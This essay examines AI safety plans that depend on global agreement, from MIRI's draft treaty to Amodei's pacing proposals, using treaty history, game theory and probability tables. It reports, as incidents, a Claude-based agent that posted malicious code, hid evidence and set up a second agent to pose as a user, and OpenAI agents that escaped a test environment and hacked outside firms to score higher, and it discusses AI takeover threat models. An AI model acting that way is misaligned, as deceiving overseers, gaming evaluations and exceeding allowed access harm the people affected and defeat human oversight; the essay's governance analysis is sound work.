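# Judging AI safety strategies that depend on unprecedented global value consensus

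## Why some AI safety plans need worldwide agreement

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but the leading AI companies are racing to do so, and people who fear the result have proposed many ways to make it safe. Some of these proposals rely on engineering. Others succeed only if nearly every important government and company accepts the same limits, or if humanity's moral values change.

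A consensus-dependent plan fails, or loses most of its benefit, unless nearly all relevant parties agree. A disagreement-tolerant plan should work even if the parties keep their conflicting values and interests. Comparing the two kinds of plan requires evidence from well outside computer science, including the history of treaties and of moral change.

### Why one careful developer may not be enough

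The worry about superintelligence starts from the difference between what an AI can do and what it aims to do. In November 2026, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). Companies shape their models partly by having people rate the answers and rewarding the model for high ratings. A model can learn to score well without acquiring the goals its trainers intended.

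Paul Christiano, who helped invent that training method and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the same audience an example. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a public site to complete a task. When the software's human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and set up a second agent to pose as a user and vouch for the code. Hinton compared supervising a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

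Christiano most fears what he calls an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", while a person who wanted to stop them, even a president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano thinks many people would quite likely die in the process. Other researchers find this too gloomy. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued over how reassuring it is that present systems mostly treat people well.

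If the danger is real, it extends beyond whoever builds the AI. The *Summary* of a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt, bluntly states that if anyone, anywhere builds a superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely result. If so, safety is a weakest-link problem, in which the party that does least sets the outcome and one defector can undo everyone else's effort. But AI also brings benefits, and no state wants to fall behind its rivals, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer that everyone stopped.

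In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano argued that if a company built a very powerful system, saw warning signs and held it back, there is a good chance the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. A less careful group could then carry on from there. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' algorithmic work. He wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take months and perhaps as much as a year.

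Restraint by one developer still has some value. If the leader stops, the world gains roughly the time the leader's nearest rival needs to catch up. But this is only a delay, and its length depends on how far ahead the leader was and how well it guards its work.

### Three families of plan

Some AI safety plans seek a worldwide agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would bar its members from developing it. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later.

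Another group of plans depends on a change in humanity's moral outlook before or during the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* examines one such change, in which future decision-makers come to understand what is morally best and act on it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote the underlying essay, think convergence on that scale is unlikely.

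Plans of the remaining type are arrangements between parties who still disagree. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine environmentalists who want to preserve ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread as much joy as possible. The environmentalists could keep the Earth while the utilitarians settle distant galaxies, and each side would get most of what it wants.

These families require very different things. The halt requires common conduct, and governments could sign even if a wish to survive were the only reason they shared. The most ambitious moral change requires value consensus, meaning agreement on what is good or right as well as on what to do. Trade requires neither, but it still depends on the parties keeping their bargains and not making threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider threats a serious danger, since a group could commit itself to producing things that others abhor unless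 those others pay.

Lasting disagreement may also be a weakness. In a lecture covered by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano warned that a system working against human control could "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government then tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might be unable to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company had caused the trouble. A plan that tolerates disagreement therefore has to work even if an AI exploits that disagreement.

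### "Everyone will not just"

Anyone who proposes a plan of the first two sorts soon meets the common objection that if your solution relies on "If everyone would just…", then "you do not have a solution", because people have never all cooperated in this way and will not start now. The wording spread as a social-media meme, and its origin is hard to trace. A columnist for the *Houston Home Journal*, a newspaper in the US state of Georgia, found it on X and quoted it in *Politics and solutions* as something "from years ago", without naming an author.

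Metanexus' *What if everybody didn't?* makes a more careful version of this complaint. It criticizes arguments of the form "our problems would be solved if everybody did X, therefore do X", which its author had heard from religious fundamentalists, libertarians, anti-war activists and hawks. The conclusion doesn't follow, because doing X may be dangerous if some people don't do it. For example, trusting everyone is safe if everyone is trustworthy, but dangerous if a few people are not. Some strategies even become more dangerous as participation approaches 100 percent, then suddenly become safe when everyone participates.

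One argument holds that superintelligence is inevitable because nobody can achieve the global coordination needed to stop every developer, or enforce the rules if they did. *Coordination by common knowledge to prevent uncontrollable AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out this argument in order to answer it. The argument relies on the "unilateralist's curse", which means that when many actors can each take a step alone, the step happens even if only the most reckless or most optimistic of them takes it.

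A description of a world in which everyone behaves well does not explain how to get there, and a plan that needs every party to cooperate becomes less likely to succeed as the number of parties grows. Suppose each developer able to build superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of holding back, independently of the rest. With two such developers, both hold back 81 percent of the time. With ten, all of them hold back only about 35 percent of the time. A *Houston Home Journal* columnist cites a useful test from Doug Collins, a former Republican congressman, who tells voters to ask any candidate with a grand proposal how they will get 218 votes, a majority of the House of Representatives. Supporters of an AI treaty should likewise explain how they will get the agreement it needs.

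A plan to pause AI may need agreement from a relatively small group rather than from everyone. In *An easy coordination problem*, AI researcher Katja Grace notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei run leading AI companies and all say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity. She asks whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if those four and the leader of China wanted one. Constantin reports a similar guess from Christiano, that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

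Grace's argument gives too little weight to how these executives keep their power. A reader replied under her post that for most of them, it may last only as long as their companies keep advancing. An executive who stopped might soon be replaced. Her point still changes the problem, because persuading a handful of people, and the investors and officials they answer to, is a hard but familiar kind of political task, unlike persuading eight billion people.

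The draft treaty relies on inspections, sanctions and control of the specialised chips that AI training requires, so the word "just" is also misleading in suggesting that a plan relies on spontaneous goodwill. Few companies make those chips or the machines that produce them, so a country that refuses to sign may still find it hard to build dangerous AI. Governments may also be able to start without a signed document. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that, before a planned meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, the China scholar Samm Sacks said that formal consensus "may be near impossible" but that the two leaders need only acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

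Using the slogan can also make agreement less likely, since a treaty that everyone thinks hopeless attracts no negotiators. *Saying that it's unfeasible will tend to make it more unfeasible*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, complains that people who like a policy on its merits still undermine its chances with shaky predictions about politics. It gives the example of the many people who said that Donald Trump would never be president, when the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave him a 30 percent chance. But optimism does not create inspectors, and it will not stop a government that has strong reasons to defect.

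### How much time there is

Which kinds of agreement are feasible depends heavily on how much time is left to reach them. In November 2026, well-informed people's estimates of that time differed by more than a decade.

Christiano's timelines are at the short end. He opened the Hinton Lectures, which Hinton hosted in Toronto on 9–11 November, with what he considered his most important point, that he sees a "high risk" of AI systems taking over within three years. He told the audience that the odds are "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but he hopes governments will step in and lower them. In his interview with Patel, published on 16 November, he put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within that year if nobody slows down.

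In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and related subjects, wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. His view had changed over the previous three months. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Part of his evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months embedded at Anthropic. METR concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

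Progress in mathematics also influenced him. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in the autumn of 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence of AI asking deep new questions. Patel replies that AI research needs such questions less than mathematics does, because a company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, and persistent trial and error can often settle that.

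Erdil is much less sure. He thinks present evidence falls well short of showing that a feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI research and the improved systems improve it further, would run for long without additional chips or outside data. In the debate with Kokotajlo, which Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20 percent chance that such a loop produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before it.

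These figures are hard to compare exactly because takeover, superintelligence and full automation are different events, and several of the estimates assume that nobody slows AI development. They also come from only four people, who argue with one another, and a broader survey might give different results. Still, the disagreement is narrower than the dates suggest. Erdil's 20 percent is high for an event of this size, and he and Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary.

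If the deadline is twelve months away, the realistic options are promises between a few companies or a few heads of government. A 2030 deadline leaves some room for the path MIRI proposes, which starts with joint declarations and secure channels between officials and only later adds binding limits and more members. A 2040 deadline makes broader treaties realistic, and perhaps some change in public morality. A plan that depends on changing the moral outlook of most of humanity therefore needs either the late deadline or another plan that delays an earlier one. The deadline is partly a matter of choice, so a small agreement that slows development for a few years could allow time for a larger one.

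Any plan that relies on people agreeing therefore has to answer four questions.

1. What kind of agreement does it need? People can follow the same rule out of conviction, for advantage or from fear of penalties, and a plan that needs shared convictions asks for far more than one that needs only shared conduct.
2. How much agreement does it need, counted both in parties and in years?
3. How likely is that agreement in the time available?
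4. What follows if the agreement fails? A treaty that still slows the race when a few countries stay out may deserve support at long odds, while one that leaves its members exposed to the first cheat needs much better ones.

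## Shared values, shared interests and mere compliance

Governments can sign the same AI treaty for very different reasons, and those reasons affect how hard the treaty is to reach and how long it is likely to last. Such agreements come in roughly four kinds, from most to least demanding: value consensus, overlapping consensus, shared interest, and compliance under inspection or threat.

### Four kinds of agreement

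Value consensus, or agreement on what is good or right, clearly exists today about slavery. Almost everyone thinks owning people is wrong, and no government defends it. Torture is a borderline case. Most states have joined the United Nations convention against it, yet many still practise it, and their officials usually deny that their methods count as torture. These governments may believe torture is wrong and use it anyway, or they may only want to avoid the consequences of defending it in public.

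An overlapping consensus exists when people support the same rules for different moral reasons. The term comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who developed the idea most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Freedom of religion is a clear example in many democracies. A Christian may support it because they believe God does not value forced belief, and an atheist because they believe people should run their own lives. Each is morally committed to the rule and would keep to it even if their own side grew strong enough to impose its views. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a borderline case. Governments that ran colonies or segregated schools voted for it, and it is hard to tell how much they acted from conviction and how much from concern for their reputations.

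Parties share an interest when each gains, by its own standards, from the same arrangement, whatever their values. The United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in eradicating smallpox. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, an American doctor later ran it, and both countries supplied vaccine during the Cold War. Neither had to think more highly of the other's political system, because both would be safer, and could stop vaccinating, once the disease was gone.

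The race between AI companies is a borderline case. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it with a standard model from game theory. Suppose two companies score the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each gives 4 to racing while the other slows, 3 to both slowing, 2 to both racing, and 1 to slowing while the other races. Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, with 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows and 2 instead of 1 if it races. Both companies therefore race and get 2, although they could have had 3. They share an interest in a mutual slowdown, but each also has an interest in cheating on it.

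Inspection can close that gap. If inspectors catch a cheating company with probability *p* and the penalty is *F* points, then cheating on a mutual slowdown is worth 4 − *pF*. Keeping the deal is worth more whenever *pF* is greater than 1, so a two-point penalty is enough if inspectors would catch cheating more than half the time. A change of belief can also remove the incentive to cheat. If both companies decide that even the winner of a race would probably lose control of its AI, racing alone may be worth less than 3 to each of them. Each will then slow down as long as it trusts the other to do so.

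Bare compliance is at the bottom of the scale. A party does what an agreement requires only because it fears the penalty. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq admitted UN weapons inspectors because the ceasefire terms required it and sanctions would continue until it obeyed. The accord on "Super Intelligence" that Donald Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is a borderline case. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, reports that the companies promised internal monitoring, board oversight and independent audits, but that the accord creates no legally binding rules. If auditors discovered a breach, the company would face little penalty beyond embarrassment.

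In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorized agreements, in which people settle on a particular result or a modest rule without agreeing on the deeper theory behind it. For instance, they may agree to protect endangered species but disagree about why species matter. Rawls looked for agreement on general principles of justice, whereas Sunstein thought that people who cannot agree on principles can often make progress by turning to particular cases. People's unstated reasons for such an agreement may be moral or selfish, so it can rest on an overlapping consensus, a shared interest or a mixture of the two. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021, urging researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about distant catastrophes to work together on the policies both groups want.

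### What the Universal Declaration could support

People who think the whole world can agree on something moral usually point to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none. Eight members abstained: the Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Honduras and Yemen did not vote, and most of Africa and much of Asia had no vote because they were still under colonial rule.

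The countries that abstained from the vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had little in common. Saudi Arabia objected to the right to change one's religion and to the article on marriage. The Soviet bloc complained that the text neglected the sovereignty of states and did too little against fascism. South Africa had begun to build apartheid, which the declaration condemned.

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain gave the best-known account of how the others agreed. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had asked thinkers from many traditions what they took human rights to be, and Maritain wrote the introduction to the volume of their answers. He describes a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

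The story comes from one of UNESCO's national commissions. A separate body of diplomats drafted the declaration and made little use of UNESCO's inquiry. But the diplomats too left the foundations out on purpose, because nobody could have agreed on them. They removed the words "by nature" from a draft sentence on where human reason and conscience come from, and Brazil gave up trying to add that God had made people in his own image. The Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, pointed out that China had its own traditions too and had refrained from putting them into the text.

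An agreement of this type can achieve a lot. The declaration gave the world a common vocabulary. Drafters of later constitutions borrowed from it, and dissidents could hold their governments to words those governments had praised. The declaration also gave diplomats a starting point for binding treaties.

The declaration could not settle what should happen when two rights conflict, or who should decide. Maritain expected liberals and communists to write nearly identical lists and then use them very differently, because each side would put a different value at the top. That is largely what happened. Negotiators took until 1966 to turn the declaration into binding law, and they had to split it into two treaties, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. The treaties came into force only in 1976. The United States has never ratified the economic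 one, and China has never ratified the civil one. Enforcement was even weaker. In 1947 the UN's human rights commission had announced that it had no power to act on complaints.

A declaration that AI must remain safe and under human control would probably do only as well as this. Every government could sign it, but they would then disagree about whether a particular company may start a particular training run, and safety depends on that decision. Sunstein's low-level agreements look more useful here than Maritain's list. Two governments that could never agree on a definition of "human control" may still agree on how many chips a data centre can hold before inspectors visit.

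### Taking the shared values away

Supporters of AI plans often speak of humanity coming together, so a plan's wording is a poor guide to what it needs. A better test is whether the plan would still work if all the parties kept the values they have today. If it would, it needs something less than value consensus.

The test holds people's values fixed but allows everything else to change, including what people know and what penalties or rewards governments face. This matters because much of the dispute over AI is factual. An American general and a Chinese official who want opposite things for the world could both come to believe that neither country can control a superintelligence. Each would then have a reason to stop, without having to adopt the other's values. A plan can also pass the test while relying on values that nearly everyone already holds, such as wanting one's children to live,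 because it does not have to create them.

Two further checks show how much less a plan needs. The first is whether each party would still sign out of self-interest if it had no moral reasons to support the plan. If so, a shared interest is enough. The second is whether any party would cheat if there were no inspectors or penalties. If so, the plan also needs enforced compliance, and its supporters have to explain who will enforce it.

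Forethought's scenario of morally enlightened decision-makers fails the first test because its whole plan is a change in values. Most current proposals pass the test.

### What recent AI proposals need

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can do so safely and keep the system under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. They presumably support the prohibition for different moral reasons, which makes their coalition an incompletely theorized agreement.

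The condition about scientists concerns a matter of fact, so people with opposed values could in principle agree that it has been met. Public buy-in is harder to classify. Someone may accept that a superintelligence would be safe and still oppose it, because it would leave people without useful work or because they think humanity should not build its own superior. If many people feel that way, strong support might require something close to an overlapping consensus on what AI is for. The signatories also do not say which public they mean. The institute's own polling, which covered Americans and not people in China, found that 64 percent wanted developers to wait for proof of safety or never to build such a system, while 5 percent favoured carrying on as now.

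Both are conditions for ending the ban. If scientists never agree, or the public never comes to support lifting it, the ban stays and the benefits of superintelligence are lost. The proposal therefore depends less on agreement than the word "consensus" suggests. The main difficulty is starting the ban and keeping it in force, which requires governments that see a shared interest and inspectors who can detect cheating. The signatories discuss neither requirement. The MIRI draft treaty is one attempt to address them.

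Employees of the leading AI companies have asked for much less. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them ask the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast AI development becomes automated. They ask only for the means to slow down if the need arises. Nolan (2026), reporting on the letter in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also stresses this limit.

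This is an appeal to shared interest. The letter's signatories write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which is a prisoner's dilemma. The tools are worth building even if nobody changes their values, and a racing company might want them in case it later becomes alarmed. One signatory comments that the effort "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make matters worse. Another looks forward to curing diseases. Both could sign because the letter asks for little. But agreeing to develop tools for slowing down doesn't commit anyone to using them, and the parties would still have to do the hard bargaining over when to slow down and by how much.

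New evidence seems to have moved opinion in the companies that summer. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reports that the incident shook Sam Altman, a leading advocate of faster AI, and led OpenAI to pause its own training. Altman then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", which he could have said without any change in his moral outlook.

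Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has gone furthest in turning this mood into policy. In September, he set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to work with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while recognizing how hard it is to verify compliance.

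Anthropic adopted the embedded evaluators on its own, so that step can begin without any agreement. Coordination among democratic companies is a matter of shared interest, though Amodei warns that parts of it are legally difficult and would need government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation to make much of this compulsory. The legislation would rest on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a pacing rule, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning limits on AI systems building their own successors with little human involvement.

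Companies would have to comply with legislation of this sort even if their executives thought the danger was nonsense. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the proposals, that a government agency could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. Parekh contrasts this with an essay that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published the same day, which calls for shared limits on how capable AI becomes without specifying who would enforce them. Both plans would limit AI development, but Altman and Brockman's relies on companies continuing to see restraint as in their interest.

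What Amodei's pacing rule limits affects how much agreement it needs. According to Parekh, Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving their models, and now prefers to block any model that reaches a dangerous level of ability without safeguards to match. This is a good reason to prefer the newer rule: a developer could go faster by making its models safer. But enforcing it requires someone to judge whether safeguards match a danger, whereas inspectors could enforce a computing limit by counting chips. An American agency can make that judgement for American companies, but rival governments trying to agree on it would reopen the kind of argument that the Universal Declaration's drafters avoided by staying silent.

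Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out fine if everyone does their job. This claim retains some of the older hope that everyone will behave well. The legislation is sounder than the claim because its inspections assume that some people will not do their jobs.

### The offer to China

Amodei's international step easily passes the values test, because it does not require China to become a democracy or share American ideals. It does less well on shared interest, since it is hard to see what China would gain from it by China's own standards.

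In the September essay he also asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, and in November he again paired talks on safety with "holding the line on export controls". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, explains the reasoning: democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects if they want to avoid falling behind. An outside slowdown that preserves the American lead suits the United States. But Bauschard argues that Chinese leaders could see an overwhelming lead as a reason to act before they lose the chance.

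Beijing responded to Amodei's essay with hostility. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as fresh evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted both to cooperate with China and to hold it back. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser blamed the essay's language, citing a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The adviser admits that the study did not cover the leaders who make such decisions.

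This exchange is limited evidence, because the ministry was answering a chief executive's blog post and nobody had made China an offer. That same month, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Harsh words about hegemony and authoritarianism did not prevent this move towards the sort of practical, low-level arrangement Sunstein had in mind.

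The terms are a bigger obstacle than the tone. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to secure a mutual one. His approach combines a shared interest in pacing with some coercion. It also treats restrictions on China as something to bargain with, whereas Amodei wants to keep the export controls in place during the talks.

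How much this matters depends on how long a slowdown has to last. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In that case, his plan mostly needs American law, and China's cooperation would be helpful but not essential. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Amodei's plan would then depend on the step whose terms China has least reason to accept.

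### Can interests hold an agreement together?

A critic may accept all these classifications and still say that agreements without shared values do not last. Rawls thought so too. He called an agreement that rests only on a balance of interests a *modus vivendi*, and gave the truce between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe as an example. Both sides believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, so either would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough to win.

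This worry is especially strong for AI, because the balance can shift quickly and in secret. A country that discovers a much cheaper way to train powerful systems may suddenly find cheating easier and more rewarding. It might also expect its lead to be permanent, leaving other countries no later chance to punish it.

Still, history gives some grounds for confidence. India and Pakistan signed a treaty in 1960 to divide the rivers of the Indus basin, and it survived wars between them in 1965, 1971 and 1999. Each needed the water, and neither could gain much by abandoning the treaty. A joint commission also exchanged data and toured the rivers. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept several nuclear agreements through decades of hostility. Common values offer less protection than the critic supposes. China and the Soviet Union were both communist and became formal allies in 1950, but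 within twenty years their soldiers were fighting on the border.

The Indus treaty also shows where the critic is right. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India decided it had more to gain from putting pressure on Pakistan and suspended the treaty, which had lasted nearly 65 years. A water treaty can be revived after a suspension because the rivers will still be there, but a government that suspended an AI treaty for six months might build something in that time that no later agreement could undo.

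Inspection is the natural remedy, and Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) proposes an AI pact built around it. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs that trigger a response and on brakes that each could enforce, so that neither had to trust the other. On this view, restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Inspection addresses secret cheating if the inspectors are good enough, but it helps less against a government that openly withdraws, since inspectors can report a withdrawal but cannot reverse it. The remaining members would also need some way to impose serious consequences for leaving.

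Rawls thought that people who first accept toleration as a compromise may grow used to it, notice its benefits and come to defend it on principle. In Europe, this took generations. An AI treaty might gain principled support in the same way, but if superintelligence is only a few years away, penalties and self-interest would have to sustain it through the most dangerous period.

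## How many must agree, and for how long

An AI agreement that relies on penalties and self-interest is easier to keep between two governments than among ten, and easier for one year than for twenty. How much easier depends on how the members' efforts combine.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each family owns a slice of land and builds its own stretch of the sea wall. Floodwater comes in wherever the wall is lowest, so everyone's safety depends on the family that builds least. Hirshleifer called this the weakest link. He contrasted it with a ring of missile batteries defending a city against one incoming missile, where only the best shot matters because a single hit is enough. With most public goods, everybody's contributions add up.

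Scott Barrett, another economist, sorted global problems along these lines in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Progress on greenhouse gases depends on the sum of all countries' cuts. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so a country that refuses to cut does only its own share of the damage. Deflecting an asteroid needs one country with a good enough rocket. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because the last infected district can reinfect all the others.

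A ban on superintelligence also looks like a weakest-link problem. On Anarchia, the neighbours could help a poor family raise its wall, but the government most likely to break an AI ban may be rich and highly capable, and it needs a reason to stop more than it needs help.

The weakest-link model also depends on three disputed assumptions. The first is that a single superintelligence could overpower everybody. If other AI systems or better defences could contain it, each reckless project would only add to the total danger, as with emissions, and cancelling any one of them would help. The second is that no developer can make superintelligence safe in time. Anyone who thinks a careful developer could build a safe one first, and then use it to protect the rest of the world, is treating safety as a best-shot problem and should want that developer to win. The third is that nobody can stop a dangerous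 project once it is under way.

Even if all this holds, partial restraint can delay development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of MIRI's draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Whether a ban lasts for decades therefore depends on the least compliant country, but a much smaller group of countries can produce a useful delay.

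### Why smallpox was solvable

Smallpox is the best evidence that rivals can solve a weakest-link problem. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, smallpox was still spreading in about thirty countries and killing perhaps two million people a year. No country could make itself safe alone. Yugoslavia had gone about forty years without a case when a pilgrim brought the virus home from Iraq in 1972, and 35 people died. Yet the last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, during the Cold War.

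Biology made this possible. Smallpox infected only people, and nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash. One dose of vaccine gave years of protection, and the freeze-dried version kept well in hot countries. Health workers could therefore find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, without reaching the whole population.

Incentives helped just as much. No government wanted its people to have smallpox. Rich countries that no longer had the disease were still paying to vaccinate their own people, so they gained by funding the campaign elsewhere. Where a government was too poor or disorganised to do its part, outsiders could supply the vaccine, money and some of the staff.

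Many governments might want a superintelligence, and the history of smallpox suggests that some might cheat on a ban. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who defected, revealed that the Soviet Union had stockpiled smallpox as a weapon while helping to eradicate the disease. It had nothing to gain by cheating on eradication, but it saw a military advantage in the stockpile and expected no inspectors. Eradication also had an end, whereas an AI ban has to hold for as long as people know how to build a superintelligence.

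### Ten actors, five years

The chance that everyone abstains shrinks with each year the agreement must last. Suppose ten governments or companies could each build superintelligence, and each has a 95 percent chance of abstaining in any given year. If each decision is independent, the probability that all ten abstain for one year is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The probability that all ten abstain for five years is 0.95^50, or about 0.08.

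If each of *n* actors independently abstains with probability *p* each year, the probability that they all abstain for *t* years is *p* to the power *n* × *t*. Actors and years count equally, so ten actors are as likely to all abstain for one year as two actors are for five.

| Each actor's yearly chance of abstaining | Actors | All abstain for 1 year | For 5 years | For 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
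| 0.95 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.08 | under 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

A long ban requires every actor to be extremely reliable. For a ban among ten independent actors to have a 90 percent chance of lasting twenty years, each actor could have only about a 1-in-1,900 chance of breaking it in any year.

But governments watch one another and react to the same disasters, so their choices about superintelligence tend to be correlated. If each of the ten still abstains 95 percent of the time but all ten always act together, the chance of a clean year rises to 0.95, and of five clean years to 0.77. If no two ever lapse in the same year, the chance of a clean year falls to 0.50. The figure of 0.60, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the pessimistic end of this range.

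Shared incentives can also make each actor more reliable. Katzke (2025) argues that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because racing raises the risks of great-power war, of losing control of the system and of undermining liberal democracy. In a trust dilemma, each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, like the two companies that fear losing control of their own AI. How much trust they need depends on how they value each outcome. Suppose each side assigns 4 to both slowing down, 3 to racing alone, 2 to both racing and 1 to slowing down alone. Each should then slow down if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so.

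The number of companies also matters. If a company faces nine others and one racer is enough to spoil the result, it has to be about 93 percent sure that each of them will not race. A large group can fail to cooperate because its members distrust one another, even if they all want the same thing. Katzke's argument also does not apply to a leader who expects a superintelligence to obey, since being the only one to race is still the best outcome for that leader.

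Inspection stops attempts to break a ban, and penalties deter them. Suppose each of the ten governments has a 5 percent chance a year of trying to break the ban, but inspectors catch and stop nine attempts in ten. The chance of going five years without a successful violation then rises from 0.08 to 0.78. If fear of punishment also cuts the chance of an attempt to 1 percent a year, it rises to 0.95. These inputs are invented, and one new way of hiding violations might defeat the inspectors everywhere at once. Still, a ban among the same ten governments could be likely to fail or likely to last, depending on how it is enforced.

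### When the most optimistic judge decides

Some people who break a ban might sincerely believe they are helping. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse and showed that good intentions do not prevent it. For example, several well-meaning scientists might each decide alone whether to publish a risky discovery. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the net benefit of publishing, and publishes if the estimate is positive. The discovery becomes public as soon as one of them publishes, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate.

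The effect is large. Suppose publication would do one unit of harm, and the scientists' errors in judging this follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each scientist has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking publication is good. The chance that at least one publishes is 58 percent with five scientists and 82 percent with ten, even though nobody is selfish or careless.

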